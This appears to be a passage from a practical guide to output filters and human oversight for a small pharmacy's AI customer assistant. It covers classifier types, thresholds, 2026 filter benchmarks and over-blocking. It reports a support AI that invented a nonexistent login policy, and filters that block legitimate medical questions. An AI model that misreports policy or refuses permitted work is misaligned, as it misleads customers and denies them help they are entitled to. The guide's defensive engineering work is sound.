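A classifier can catch a threat or an insult that no list contains, because it responds to more than individual words. But it only covers the categories it was trained on. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, a comparison made in partnership with NVIDIA, lists all 23 categories for one of NVIDIA's safety models. The closest to the pharmacy's rule is "Unauthorized Advice", which might or might not cover a stated dose.

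Language also limits output filters. Chu and colleagues give the example of the Mandarin word *xífù*, which commonly means "daughter-in-law" in Taiwan and often "wife" elsewhere. They further trained an existing classifier, Llama Guard 3, on about 16,000 Taiwanese prompts, using one workstation with a single graphics card. A small company could afford that much computing, but the labelling would be harder because at least two people had to judge each of nearly 3,000 candidate prompts.

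A related kind of filter converts each message into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings, and looks up the nearest known examples. *Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) compared this design with three others for products at Uber. The embedding filter was the fastest, but someone had to maintain a collection of examples for every product, and it worked poorly on requests unlike any of those examples.

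### Models that read the policy

OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, released in October 2025, takes a written policy and a text to check against it. The model writes out its reasoning about the policy before giving a verdict. Developers can change the rules by editing the policy, without retraining the model. It comes in two sizes, with about 20 billion and 120 billion parameters, and the weights of both are free to download.

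OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) suggests policies of 400 to 600 tokens, with instructions, definitions, criteria and a few borderline examples. The pharmacy's rule on medical advice already has most of these parts. The developer also specifies the form of the answer, which can be a bare 0 or 1, the number of the broken rule, or a short explanation for the log. In March 2026 OpenAI added ready-made policies for products that teenagers use, announced in *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026).

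A model of this kind, given the pharmacy's rule as its policy, has a good chance of flagging "most people just have it along with tonight's", because the rule covers combining medicines and gives "most people" as an example of a forbidden hint. The main drawback is the time and computing it needs. OpenAI also reports that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of well-labelled examples can do better.

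Several models released in 2026 keep the written policy but skip the written reasoning. Shieldstral, from the French company Mistral, has 3 billion parameters and answers one yes-or-no question about a text, such as "Does this reply tell the customer how to take a medicine?" Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues (2026), in *Shieldstral*, explain that the model produces one number for "yes" and one for "no", and that a formula converts the two into a score:

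s = e^(yes) / (e^(yes) + e^(no))

If the numbers are 1.5 for "yes" and −0.5 for "no", the score is 4.48 / (4.48 + 0.61), or 0.88. The standard threshold is 0.5, so the filter would flag the reply. In Mistral's own tests on unfamiliar policies, the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard model still did slightly better, but it generated long reasoning each time.

Checking one rule per call takes a lot of computation when there are many rules. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) made ten calls to Shieldstral for each post to apply ten harm labels from a policy for the social network Bluesky. PolicyLM-1.7B, which Ponak and colleagues introduced in October 2026, instead scores several categories in one pass, fast enough for live chat. *Jev-Guard* (2026) first selects the relevant policy from a tree of policies and then classifies the text, which takes 240 milliseconds on average for both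 steps.

Ponak writes in *Welcoming Mistral's Shieldstral to the ROOST Model Community* that most open safety models released in 2026 accept a policy from the developer. ROOST is a non-profit that supplies open safety tools. Ponak also warns that such a model may follow the judgement it acquired in training when that conflicts with the developer's rule. For example, the pharmacy forbids the assistant to repeat the dose printed on a customer's own label. Most people would consider repeating it harmless, so a filter could easily let it through. The company should test its most unusual rules first.

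A filter's results also depend on what its policy lists. Pal and colleagues tested filters on about 2,200 labelled messages. The filter caught 14.5% of requests outside the product's purpose when it had only a list of forbidden intents, and 83.3% when it had a list of permitted intents. The researchers had used the same permitted list to label the messages, which probably inflated the second figure, but the gap is too large for that to explain all of it. The pharmacy's filter policy should therefore list the assistant's five permitted purposes as well as the bans.

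A determined user can sometimes get past any of these filters, so none of them should be the only protection against a serious harm.

### Where a filter can sit

| Place | Pharmacy example | Added delay |
|---|---|---|
| The customer's message | Flags a hint of self-harm | Often none, if the model starts work at the same time |
| The finished reply | Stops advice about a missed tablet | The time to write the whole reply, plus one check |
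| The reply as it streams | Cuts off an insult before the next sentence | The time to write one sentence, plus a check for each sentence |
| A tool call before it runs | Stops a refund for an item from another order | One check |

Checking the customer's message costs little, and if the check blocks a message before the main model runs, the pharmacy doesn't pay for a reply. But this check can't catch a harmful answer to an innocent question, which is the usual problem when customers ask about medicines, so the pharmacy also needs to check replies.

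Most chat products stream their replies, showing the words as the model produces them, which complicates output checks. Suppose the model produces 40 tokens a second and a reply has 160. With no filter, the first words appear almost at once. If the filter waits for the finished reply, the customer sees nothing for four seconds, plus the time for the check. Checking sentence by sentence cuts the first wait to under a second, but a sentence can seem harmless until the next one arrives. For example, "Lots of people ask about that" would pass, and the customer would have read it before the filter stopped the advice that followed. The pharmacy should probably hold the whole reply and show a typing indicator, because a wrong dose is worse than a four-second wait.

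Uber's filters hold each request and reply until it has been checked, so Pal and colleagues wanted each check to take less than a tenth of a second. They chose an open model with a median response time of 95 milliseconds and ran it on Uber's own servers, because models rented from OpenAI and Anthropic could not consistently meet the limit. The company of eight doesn't need such a strict limit, since its 10,000 messages a day average one every nine seconds. Ponak notes that Shieldstral runs on a single consumer graphics card.

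Uber's researchers did not apply their filters to the steps between the request and the reply. In the pharmacy, a check on the reply alone could run after the refund had gone out. The developer should separately check each tool call that moves money or changes a record. The delay can add up when an agent makes many calls, although faster models help. *Jev-Guard* reduced the average time for such checks from 4.80 seconds per task, with a language model as judge, to 1.33 seconds.

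A slow check can also run after the reply has gone out. OpenAI does this in some cases so that users don't have to wait but the company can still step in. This would work for the pharmacy's delivery times, since an employee can correct a mistake the next morning, but not for doses, because the customer may already have taken the wrong one.

### What happens after a flag

A filter only produces a verdict, and the developer has to decide in advance what the software does next. It can respond in five ways:

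- **Block** the text and show an error or a refusal. This is simple, but it leaves the customer with nothing.
- **Redact** the offending part, such as a stranger's postcode, and send the rest. This works only when the rest still makes sense.
- **Replace** the reply with a fixed answer that a person wrote for this situation.
- **Regenerate** the reply, usually with a note to the model about what went wrong.
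- **Send** the conversation to a person.

Regenerating a blocked reply may keep the customer from noticing a problem, but each new attempt is another chance for a bad reply to get through. If a filter misses one bad reply in ten and the model keeps producing bad ones, three attempts give a 27% chance that one of them reaches the customer. It is safer to retry once and then send a fixed answer. When adding a new rule, the developer can begin by only logging the replies it flags. Similarly, after launching a product, Uber runs its filter on real traffic for a time without blocking anything.

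Blocking is a poor response to the customer who hinted at suicide while complaining about a late delivery. If a filter flags the incoming message and the customer then sees "I can't help with that", they have been refused help just after raising the subject and may not mention it again. A better reply acknowledges what they wrote, gives a crisis line number, offers to connect them with someone, and still deals with the late parcel. The software should also alert the pharmacist on duty, because the customer may have medicines on the way.

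A crude filter on the assistant's replies could block that better reply too, since it mentions suicide. The filter has to separate text that encourages self-harm from text written by or for someone who needs support. Calvi and colleagues used separate training categories for "Suicide & Self-Harm" and "Need Suicide Support". OpenAI sorts its models' outputs into detailed categories, including for self-harm, to determine how best to respond. OpenAI's *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse*, published in November 2026, describes a similar approach to a different harm, with measures that interrupt harmful behaviour and direct people towards help.

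### One reply through three layers

OpenAI runs small, fast classifiers to find content in areas such as self-harm and biology, and sends only that content to a slower model that reasons about the policy. The company of eight could copy this arrangement and put a few cheap rules in front of it. Suppose the assistant has written this reply to the customer with the torn box:

"I'm sorry your box arrived damaged. I've requested a refund of £8.40. As for yesterday's tablet, most people just have it along with tonight's."

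```
function check_reply(message, reply, customer):

    # Layer 1: cheap rules, run on every reply
    if reply contains a postcode not in allowed_postcodes(customer):
        return SEND_TO_PERSON
    if reply contains "take" followed closely by a number:
        return FIXED_MEDICINE_ANSWER

    # Layer 2: fast classifier, run on every remaining reply
    score = about_taking_medicine(message, reply)     # from 0 to 1
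    if score < 0.2:
        return SEND_REPLY

    # Layer 3: policy-reading model, run only on what is left
    verdict = policy_model(MEDICAL_ADVICE_RULE, message, reply)
    if verdict is "0":
        return SEND_REPLY
    if verdict is "1":
        return FIXED_MEDICINE_ANSWER
    return SEND_TO_PERSON      # no answer, or an unreadable one
```

The reply contains no postcode and never uses the word "take", so it passes the first layer. The classifier scores it 0.83 for discussing how to take a medicine, well above 0.2. The third layer compares the reply with the pharmacy's rule and returns 1, because the reply suggests combining a missed tablet with the next one. The software sends the fixed answer instead and refers the question to a pharmacist. The refund request is a separate tool call with its own check, so blocking the reply doesn't cancel it, and the software can add a line saying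 the refund is awaiting approval.

Both models receive the customer's message as well as the reply. Without the message, "Yes, that should be fine" could be about taking two tablets or leaving a parcel with a neighbour. The last line of the code stops the reply from being sent if the policy-reading model times out or returns something other than 0 or 1. Otherwise, an outage would switch off the most careful check without anyone noticing.

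The company might not have enough examples to train the classifier in the second layer. It could instead use a single-pass model such as Shieldstral, with the question "Does this conversation discuss taking a medicine?" If 600 of the day's 10,000 replies fit that description, the slow model runs 600 times and at least 9,000 customers don't have to wait for it. But if the second layer fails to pass on a relevant reply, the slow model cannot correct the mistake. The second layer therefore needs a low threshold, so that it passes on nearly all relevant replies, even though many will turn out to be harmless.

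### Fluent false statements

In April 2025, an AI customer support system called "Sam" told users of Cursor, an AI coding tool made by the startup Anysphere, about a login policy that did not exist. The users had written to support because they were logged out when they switched between devices. *A customer support AI went rogue* (Goldman, 2025) reports that Sam's email called the logouts "expected behavior" under a new login policy. According to eWeek, the email described "one device per subscription as a core security feature".

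Users posted the reply on Reddit and Hacker News, and some reported cancelling their subscriptions. Michael Truell, one of Cursor's founders, apologised and told users they could use several devices. Slashdot's *Cursor AI's Own Support Bot Hallucinated Its Usage Policy*, which summarises a report in The Register, attributes the logouts to a fault in how the software managed sessions.

The filters described so far would probably not have stopped that email. It contained no banned words or personal data, and its format was ordinary. A classifier for harmful content would probably have passed it, because it was a polite message about account security. Even a model with a written policy could not have recognised the claim as false without Cursor's real terms, because an invented rule can be worded just like a real one. For factual errors, IMDA recommends examining the application's document retrieval.

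A grounding check compares the reply with source documents. The software splits the reply into separate factual claims, and a model determines whether the documents support, contradict or don't mention each one. If the sources had included Cursor's real terms, they wouldn't have supported the claim about one device, and the software could have sent the email to an employee. In the pharmacy, the check would catch the assistant telling a customer that they have 14 days to return an item when the retrieved policy allows 30.

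The software should check claims about what the assistant did, such as "I've requested a refund", against the record of tool calls. The standard prompt for IBM's Granite Guardian, one of the models in the comparison by Artificial Analysis, instructs it to use conversations, documents and tools to reach its verdict.

A grounding check will pass a wrong answer if the document behind it is wrong or out of date, such as a refusal based on last year's returns policy. It also doesn't detect omissions, such as a reply that leaves out the customer's statutory rights. The model that compares claims with documents can also make mistakes, particularly when the answer depends on a calculation, such as whether a parcel delivered on 3 November is still within the 30-day returns period.

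Customers ask about a few facts constantly, such as the returns period, the opening hours and the refund amount. The company can avoid the problem for these by inserting them from the database into a fixed sentence instead of letting the model write them. The grounding check then handles the less predictable questions, where customers find it hardest to recognise an invented policy.

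## How accurate are output filters, and how should they be set?

Suppose 10 of the pharmacy assistant's 10,000 daily replies are harmful, for example because they state a dose. The company installs an output filter with a detection rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 2%. The filter catches 9 of the 10 harmful replies. It also flags 2% of the 9,990 harmless ones, or about 200. Only 9 of the 209 flagged replies are harmful, so the filter's precision is about 4%.

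This happens because harmless replies outnumber harmful ones by 999 to 1. If a share p of all replies is harmful, and the filter has detection rate d and false positive rate f, then:

precision = d × p / (d × p + f × (1 − p))

Catching all 10 harmful replies would barely improve the filter's precision, which would stay below 5%. Cutting the false positive rate to 0.2% would leave only 20 wrong flags and raise precision to 31%. When two filters have similar detection rates, a small developer should choose the one with fewer false positives, even if the difference looks tiny.

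Published precision figures can be misleading because test sets contain far more harmful text than real traffic does. Chu and colleagues, who adapted the Llama Guard 3 filter to Taiwanese usage, tested it on 665 messages, a fifth of them unsafe. The unadapted filter had a precision of 84%. With the same detection rate (56%) and false positive rate (2.6%), its precision on the pharmacy's traffic would be about 2%.

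Wrong flags also affect some customers more than others. If 600 of the day's replies are about medicines, a filter for medical advice will probably make most of its 200 mistakes among those 600. About a third of the customers who ask about medicines would then lose a harmless answer.

### Setting the threshold

A filter with 4% precision can still be worth having, depending on what each kind of mistake costs. Suppose a reply has probability p of being harmful. Sending it has an expected cost of p × C_miss, where C_miss is the cost of letting a harmful reply through. Blocking it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_block, where C_block is the cost of blocking a harmless reply. Blocking is cheaper when:

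(1 − p) × C_block < p × C_miss

which rearranges to:

p > C_block / (C_block + C_miss)

If missing a harmful reply is 50 times as bad as blocking a harmless one, the company should block any reply with more than a 1/51, or about 2%, chance of being harmful. That includes a reply that is 97% likely to be harmless. A threshold of 50%, a common default, makes sense only if the two mistakes are equally bad.

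By this rule, the filter described above is worth using, because 4% of the replies it flags are harmful and the threshold is 2%. It prevents 9 misses, which together are as bad as 450 wrongful blocks, and it wrongly blocks only 200 replies. If a miss were only 10 times as bad as a wrongful block, the threshold would be 9% and the filter would do more harm than good.

The company only has to estimate how many times worse it is to miss a harmful answer than to block a harmless one, and it should do so separately for each kind of harm. A wrong dose could put someone in hospital, while a wrongly blocked answer about medicines means a wait for the pharmacist. For a rude reply the ratio might be 5 to 1, which gives a threshold of 17%. The ratio also depends on what happens after a flag. A fixed answer that offers a pharmacist inconveniences the customer less than an error message does, so the company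 can block more often.

The rule works only if the filter's scores are calibrated, meaning, for example, that 2% of the replies that score 0.02 are harmful. A score between 0 and 1 may not be a true probability of harm. Suppose a supplier calibrated its filter on a test set in which half the texts were harmful. A score of 0.5 then gives no evidence either way, so a reply with that score in the pharmacy's traffic has only the background probability of harm, 0.1%. A reply would need a score of about 0.95 on that supplier's scale to have a 2% chance of being harmful. A company that set the threshold at 0.02 would block a huge number of harmless replies.

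To check calibration, the company can group logged replies by score and have someone label a sample from each group. If 5 of 250 replies that scored around 0.95 are harmful, then 0.95 is roughly the right threshold. This estimate is rough because it rests on only five cases, and the company should repeat the check whenever the filter or the base model changes.

### Adding a second filter

Suppose one filter misses 10% of harmful replies and another misses 20%, and the software blocks a reply if either flags it. If their mistakes are independent, together they miss 10% × 20% = 2%. Their false positive rates roughly add up, so if those are 2% and 3%, the pair wrongly flags 4.9% of harmless replies, or nearly 500 a day.

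The 2% figure is usually too optimistic because some harmful replies, such as "most people just have it along with tonight's", are hard for many filters to catch. The first filter misses 10 of every 100 harmful replies. If the second misses 6 of those 10, the pair misses 6%. If it misses all 10, it adds only false alarms. Filters probably miss more of the same replies when they share a base model, training data or a written policy. The company can measure this overlap by running both filters on the same harmful examples and counting the ones that both miss.

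The software could instead block a reply only when both filters flag it. If the filters make mistakes independently, this would wrongly block only about 6 harmless replies a day, but it would miss 28% of the harmful ones. That miss rate might be acceptable for rudeness but not for doses.

### What the 2026 comparisons found

Several research teams compared filters in 2026. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) tested 23 of them on 1,300 pairs of a user's message and a model's reply, with harmful replies in 1,000 pairs and harmless replies in 300. Some filters were specialised models trained to detect unsafe text, and others were general models given a short instruction to answer 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless. None of the researchers works for a company that sells filters. The table gives some of the results, with costs for checking one reply at a time.

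| Filter | Type | Detection rate | False positive rate | Delay per check | Cost per 1,000 checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3B | General | 96.1% | 6.9% | 0.44 s | $0.01 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B, strict mode | Specialised | 95.8% | 0.0% | 0.13 s | $0.09 |
| GPT-5.2 | General | 95.4% | 0.0% | 1.12 s | $0.95 |
| gpt-oss-120b | General | 94.6% | 0.2% | 0.76 s | $0.11 |
| Lakera Guard | Specialised | 93.9% | 14.0% | 0.21 s | Free tier |
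| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | Specialised | 90.2% | 0.0% | 0.52 s | $0.10 |
| Llama Guard 4 | Specialised | 82.3% | 2.7% | 0.32 s | $0.10 |
| OpenAI's moderation service | Specialised | 69.9% | 0.7% | 0.32 s | Free |
| ShieldGemma 2B | Specialised | 18.0% | 0.0% | 0.04 s | $0.03 |

The best specialised filters and the best general models did not differ significantly in detection. By group median, the specialised filters were about five times faster, partly because many of them ran on the researchers' own machines, with no network delay. Among filters rented over the internet, the specialised ones were about three times faster. Cost hardly matters at the pharmacy's scale, since even GPT-5.2 would cost only $9.50 a day to check 10,000 replies.

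A filter with a zero in the table flagged none of the 300 harmless replies, but its actual false positive rate could still be 1.3%, the top of the researchers' 95% interval. That would mean 130 wrong flags a day. The company can use the test to reject a filter that flags 14% of harmless text, but not to rank the filters near zero. The researchers also left out borderline content, which includes the pharmacy's difficult cases.

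A filter's settings can matter as much as the choice of filter. Waibl and colleagues found that Qwen3Guard's detection rate fell from 95.8% in strict mode, which counts its "controversial" label as harmful, to 88.8% when that label counted as safe. For general models, the wording of the instruction had a similar effect. In classifying users' messages, GPT-5.2 was right 94% of the time with a one-line instruction and 86% to 90% of the time with longer ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did better with the longer instructions, improving from about 75% to 85%. A small company that uses a general model as its filter should try several wordings on its own examples.

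Ministral 3B and a filter called PolyGuard-Qwen both caught 92.9% of users' harmful messages, but only PolyGuard-Qwen differed significantly from the leader, Qwen3Guard, in a test that compares two filters message by message. This may be because PolyGuard-Qwen, which also uses a Qwen model, missed mostly the same messages as Qwen3Guard plus a few more, while Ministral missed different ones. If so, Ministral would be better as a second filter at catching what Qwen3Guard misses, though it would also add many false alarms.

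Filters did much worse on a harder test. *TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,993 safe and unsafe prompts in English and Chinese and had four models respond to them, including two that had been altered so that they seldom refused. Three other AI models labelled the results by majority vote, and people labelled the cases in which none of the three could quote valid evidence. The study scored 18 filters by F1, the harmonic mean of precision and detection rate, which is 100% for a perfect filter. The average F1 for final replies was 70.5%. The best filter, YuFeng-XGuard 8B, reached 86.1%, but it missed 10.6% of the unsafe replies and wrongly flagged 14.8% of the safe ones. At that rate, it would wrongly flag almost 1,500 of the pharmacy's replies a day.

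Qwen3Guard 8B, which made almost no mistakes on harmless text in the first comparison, had an F1 of 83.6% in this test. Refusals may explain part of the difference, because many of the safe replies here were responses to unsafe prompts. A filter that reacts to the topic would flag a careful refusal along with a harmful answer. The pharmacy has the same problem, because "I can't say whether to take two tablets, but a pharmacist can" is on the same topic as the reply its filter is meant to block.

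Wu and colleagues also checked whether filters that explain their verdicts identified the right part of the text. The explanations overlapped very little with the passages the labellers had picked out, and the best score for final replies was under 14%. A pharmacist who checks a flagged reply should therefore read all of it, not just the passage the filter identifies.

Medical questions are another weak spot. *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested four filters that screen incoming messages, using 1,100 harmful medical queries and 1,000 harmless questions from a medical licensing exam. The harmful queries covered topics such as covert poisoning and deliberate overdose, and were often worded like a clinician's question. OpenAI's moderation service blocked only 46% of them, and wrongly blocked 0.2% of the exam questions. The other three filters caught 95%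 to 99% of the harmful queries but wrongly blocked 3.8% to 7.4% of the harmless ones.

One of those three was ShieldGemma 2B, which caught about 95% of the harmful medical queries but only 18% of the harmful replies in the table above. The tests used different material, but such a large gap probably means the two teams also set the filter up differently. A detection rate from one benchmark is therefore weak evidence of how a filter will perform in another company's product. None of these tests measured how well a filter enforces the pharmacy's own rule. A customer who asks about a missed tablet has no harmful intent, and most general filters are not designed to block a sensible answer.

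Local language can make a similar difference. Chu and colleagues trained Llama Guard 3 further on Taiwanese messages, which raised its detection rate from 56% to 94% and cut its false positive rate from 2.6% to 0.2%. About 69% of the unsafe messages the original filter missed used a mock-question format popular on Taiwanese forums. Qwen3Guard had far more Mandarin training data, but its strict mode wrongly flagged 21 safe messages, 18 of them about politics.

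These results may overstate the adapted filter's accuracy, because the test messages came from the same collection as the training data. The 0.2% is one message out of 532, and the test covered only users' messages, not replies. Still, a version trained on only 1,078 examples caught 98% of unsafe messages with a false positive rate of 1.7%, so a small company could try adapting a filter. If many of a pharmacy's customers write in Polish, the company should at least test its filter in Polish, even if the supplier lists the language as supported.

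### Over-blocking

A filter that flags everything catches every harmful example, so a safety test with only harmful examples will make an overcautious filter look excellent. Pal and colleagues found that the smaller models they considered for Uber's products were overcautious. A model with 3 billion parameters approved only 49% to 67% of legitimate requests, depending on the sample, and models with 7 and 8 billion parameters approved between 77% and 93%. The model they chose, with 30 billion parameters, approved at least 99%, but it also let through more attacks than the smaller ones.

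These were general models following a written policy. Specialised training seems to make up for small size. In the comparison by Waibl and colleagues, a version of Qwen3Guard with 0.6 billion parameters caught 92.8% of harmful replies and wrongly flagged 0.7% of harmless ones.

Over-blocking can also replace a good answer with a worse one. Li and colleagues put a filter in front of a Llama model that already handled most harmful medical queries well. The share of unsafe answers fell from 1.6% to 0.1%. But the model's score for responding safely and usefully, for example by directing the person to a doctor, fell from 96.2 to 1.3 out of 100, because the filter blocked the queries.

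Some filters react to the wording of a request more than its meaning. *Omni-UBench* (Wang, Chen et al., 2026) tested filters that handle text, images, sound and video. The filters often flagged harmless requests that used phrases common in attacks. They also flagged some inputs after the researchers replaced the content with blanks. The company of eight, whose filter receives the customer's message together with the reply, can run a simple version of that test by replacing the reply with neutral filler text. If the filter still flags the pair, it is probably reacting to the message rather than the reply.

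Public test sets for over-blocking include XSTest, which has 250 safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones. IMDA points out that these sets suit narrow products poorly, because a pharmacy assistant is right to decline many safe requests unrelated to its job. The company should write its own test set, with messages such as "these tablets are killing my stomach, can I send the rest back?" and "which parcel has the 500 mg box in it?"

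Adding bans to a filter's policy tends to increase wrongful blocks. When Pal and colleagues added a list of forbidden intents to a refined list of permitted ones, the share of bad messages that got through fell from 4.7% to 2.0%, but wrongful blocks rose from 3.6% to 8.2%. They had gained more earlier by reading the filter's mistakes and rewording the permitted list, which cut the share of bad messages that got through from 9.9% to 4.7% without increasing wrongful blocks.

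### Finding out why a filter failed

IMDA sets out a procedure for learning from a filter's mistakes. The developer collects harmful texts that the filter missed and harmless texts that it blocked, then looks up the filter's score for each text in the log. If there is no record, the developer runs the text through the filter again. The score helps identify the cause of the mistake, and each cause has its own remedy.

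| Mistake | What the developer finds | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Missed harm | The score is far below the threshold, so the filter did not recognise the harm | Add a different filter or a rule for this kind of text |
| Missed harm | The score is just below the threshold | Lower the threshold for this category and expect more wrongful blocks |
| Wrongful block | The score is high although the text is harmless | Give the filter examples or clarify its policy |
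| Wrongful block | The score is just above the threshold | Raise the threshold, mainly for less serious harms |
| Wrongful block | A word or pattern matched harmless text | Narrow the rule |

The last row applies to the pharmacy's rule against "take" followed closely by a number. The rule catches "take 2 tablets" but also "delivery should take 3 days", so customers who ask about a late parcel would get an offer to speak to a pharmacist. The rule has no threshold to adjust, but the developer could require a word such as "tablet", "capsule" or "mg" nearby.

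The developer also needs a reliable way to find mistakes. Pal and colleagues warn that the share of messages a filter blocks is not an error rate, because it doesn't show which blocks were right. In their procedure, a stronger model judges a sample of real messages without seeing the filter's decisions. People then review the cases where the two disagree and some where they agree. The researchers also test each change on different examples from the ones that prompted it, because retesting on the same examples wouldn't show whether the filter handles new ones correctly.

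### How many tests are enough?

The rule of thumb for the 200 dose questions has a short derivation. If the true failure rate is q, the chance that n independent tests all pass is (1 − q)^n. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for q gives approximately:

q = 3/n

If a system passes n tests without a failure, its developer can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. With 300 tests the limit is 1%, and with 3,000 it is 0.1%. A single failure raises the limit to about 4.7/n, or 1.6% for 300 tests.

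A pass mark means little without the number of tests it applies to. IMDA recommends setting the mark before testing, so that nobody changes it after seeing the results, and allowing no failures for the most serious harms, such as content about self-harm. But a system that passes all of 100 tests could still fail 3% of the time. IMDA also describes tests of a public health chatbot in Singapore, which included about 500 benchmark cases. If the chatbot had passed them all, its failure rate on similar questions could still have been 0.6%.

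The formula assumes that the tests are independent and resemble real use. Asking 100 questions three times each does not amount to 300 independent tests, although repetition is useful because a model's answers vary. Slightly rewording the questions also adds little. After a failure, the developer should fix the fault and then test with new cases, because the old ones can now show only that the known faults are gone.

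Measuring a filter's detection rate requires harmful replies, and real traffic contains very few. Suppose an employee spends a full day reading 1,000 random replies that the filter passed and finds no harm. Up to 0.3% of passed replies could still be harmful, or about 30 a day. The assistant produces only 10 harmful replies a day in total, so the test doesn't show that the filter catches any of them. Reading only conversations about medicines is more efficient. If 300 unflagged replies from those conversations contain no harm, the filter misses at most about six harmful replies a day.

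The company can also produce harmful examples by running the assistant without its system prompt and keeping the replies that state a dose. It should mix in examples that people or other models wrote. In an early run by Waibl and colleagues, a Mistral filter detected 97% of harmful messages, many of which another Mistral model had written. When a different model paraphrased those messages, the rate fell to 94%, while the other filters' results hardly changed. The researchers concluded that the filter had partly been detecting the related model's writing style.

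### Does a capable base model still need a filter?

Some developers argue that a good enough base model makes a separate filter unnecessary, and some evidence supports them. In the tests by Li and colleagues, GPT-5.3 without a filter gave unsafe answers to only 0.2% of the harmful medical queries. Wang and colleagues found that large general models can moderate content well without special training, so developers might reasonably expect a model that can recognise a harmful reply not to write one.

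Filters also need to be more precise as models improve, because harmful replies become rarer. If the assistant produced one harmful reply a day instead of 10, the filter from the start of this section would still wrongly block 200 harmless ones. If missing a harmful reply is 50 times as bad as blocking a harmless one, that filter is worth running only when there are more than about four harmful replies a day. With a false positive rate of 0.2%, the break-even point falls to about one every two days.

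But a base model's good record may not survive an upgrade or fine-tuning. GPT-5.5 gave unsafe answers to 4.1% of the same queries, about 20 times the rate of GPT-5.3. A related OpenAI model judged the answers, so both rates may be too low. Fine-tuning can do far more damage. One Llama model gave unsafe answers to 1.6% of the queries, but a version that others had trained further on medical material did so for 61.2%. Another medical version rose only to 4.8%, so the effect depends on how the training is done, and a small company would have to test its own model to know the result.

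A separate filter also doesn't depend on the base model following its instructions. If a long conversation leads the assistant to ignore its system prompt, a filter that checks each reply against the pharmacy's rule can still catch the dose. This works best when the filter comes from a different model family, because the two models are then less likely to make the same mistakes.

The case for a filter is therefore strongest where a miss is dangerous and a wrongful block does little harm. The pharmacy should keep its dose check even with an excellent base model, because a false alarm at worst means a wait for the pharmacist. A good model almost never produces insults unprompted, so the company could log replies flagged as insulting without blocking them. If three months of flags contain no real insult, it can switch that check off and run it again for a few weeks whenever the base model changes.

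## Which decisions should wait for a person?

The eight-person company cannot have someone approve 10,000 replies a day, and most customers would rather know immediately where their parcel is than wait for a person to check the answer. The company has to choose the few decisions that should wait for a person and decide what that person does, because "human oversight" can mean at least four different arrangements.

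### Four arrangements

With a human in the loop, a person must approve an action before it happens. For example, a clerk might have to agree to each refund before the pharmacy pays it. This can stop every mistake the reviewer recognises, including the first, but it takes the reviewer's time and delays the customer even when the proposal is right.

With live supervision, the system acts on its own while a person watches and can stop it. Nobody can follow a new message every nine seconds, but an employee could watch a chart of refunds per hour and switch off the refund function if the figure jumped from 10 to 200. Some wrong refunds would have gone out by then. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), Singapore's guidance on AI agents, warns that agents work so fast that unauthorised actions are hard to catch before they do harm.

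Checking a sample afterwards shows how often the system goes wrong and in what way. The rarer the fault a company wants to find, the larger the sample it needs. If 2% of the assistant's refund refusals are wrong, a random sample of 50 refusals has a 64% chance of including at least one wrong refusal, and a sample of 150 has a 95% chance.

An appeal lets the person affected ask for a human decision. It takes little staff time, because staff look only at disputed cases, and it can reveal mistakes that nobody at the company thought to check for. But like a "report this answer" button, it works only if customers notice the mistake. The National Artificial Intelligence Centre asks companies to make appeals accessible and understandable, to offer them at the right moment, and to let the people who read complaints start a remedy. A button under every refusal reading "Ask a person to look at this"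 would probably meet that standard, but a clause in the terms and conditions would hardly do so.

IMDA has its own four-level scale, from an agent that needs approval for every action to one that works alone, though someone may audit its actions later. The scale measures how often the agent has to ask for approval. It doesn't cover appeals, which customers may need at any level.

### Choosing an arrangement

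The company can sort the assistant's actions by how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, whether the action affects the customer's legal rights or something comparable, how unsure the system is, and how long a mistake would go unnoticed.

IMDA describes how Dayos, an automation company in Singapore, used a similar test before it let an agent handle its internal IT requests. Dayos scored each type of request on severity, reversibility, and whether a person could realistically review each step. The agent handles about 60% of requests, such as password resets, on its own, with a biweekly audit of a sample. For another 30%, the agent diagnoses the problem and proposes a fix, but an engineer has to approve it. The agent doesn't handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes.

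Dayos classes requests for access to systems as fully reversible. That is debatable, since a company can withdraw access but can't retrieve what someone copied in the meantime. The pharmacy can't take back a chat reply either once a customer has read it. The test should be whether it can repair the consequences in time, as it can with a wrong delivery date but often can't with a wrong dose.

A model's stated confidence is a poor measure of uncertainty. Cursor's support bot, for example, cited a policy that did not exist. Better warning signs are a missing order record, two retrieved documents that conflict, or different answers when the software runs the same request twice. The software could send a normally automatic action to a person when it detects any of these.

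The National Artificial Intelligence Centre notes that the longer it takes someone responsible to discover a failure, the greater the risk.

| Action | Harm if wrong | Can staff undo it? | Legal or similar effect? | Uncertainty | When a mistake would show | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Say where a parcel is | Low | Yes | No | Low | Within days | Automatic, with a sample checked |
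| Pay a refund of £8.40 | Low | With difficulty | Small | Medium | When someone checks the accounts | Approval at first, later automatic below a limit |
| Refuse a refund | Low to medium | Yes, if they find out | Possibly, where the customer has statutory rights | Medium | Perhaps never | Large sample and an appeal button |
| Suspend an account for suspected fraud | High, if medicines stop arriving | Partly | Probably | High | Within days | A person decides, with an appeal |
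| Answer a question about a missed tablet | High | No | Possibly serious for health | High | Perhaps too late | A pharmacist answers |
| Respond to a hint of self-harm | Very high | No | Possibly serious for health | High | Perhaps too late | Prepared reply at once, and a person takes over |

The company could tighten human oversight of refunds by letting the assistant accept a request or pass it to a person, but never refuse one. The staff who approve payments would then also see the requests that the assistant would otherwise have refused.

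The message about self-harm is an exception. Its scores are the worst in the table, which would normally mean that a person must approve any reply before it goes out. But a distressed customer who sees nothing for 20 minutes may leave, so the wait could do harm. The company should instead have a qualified person write the reply in advance, and then bring someone into the conversation as fast as it can.

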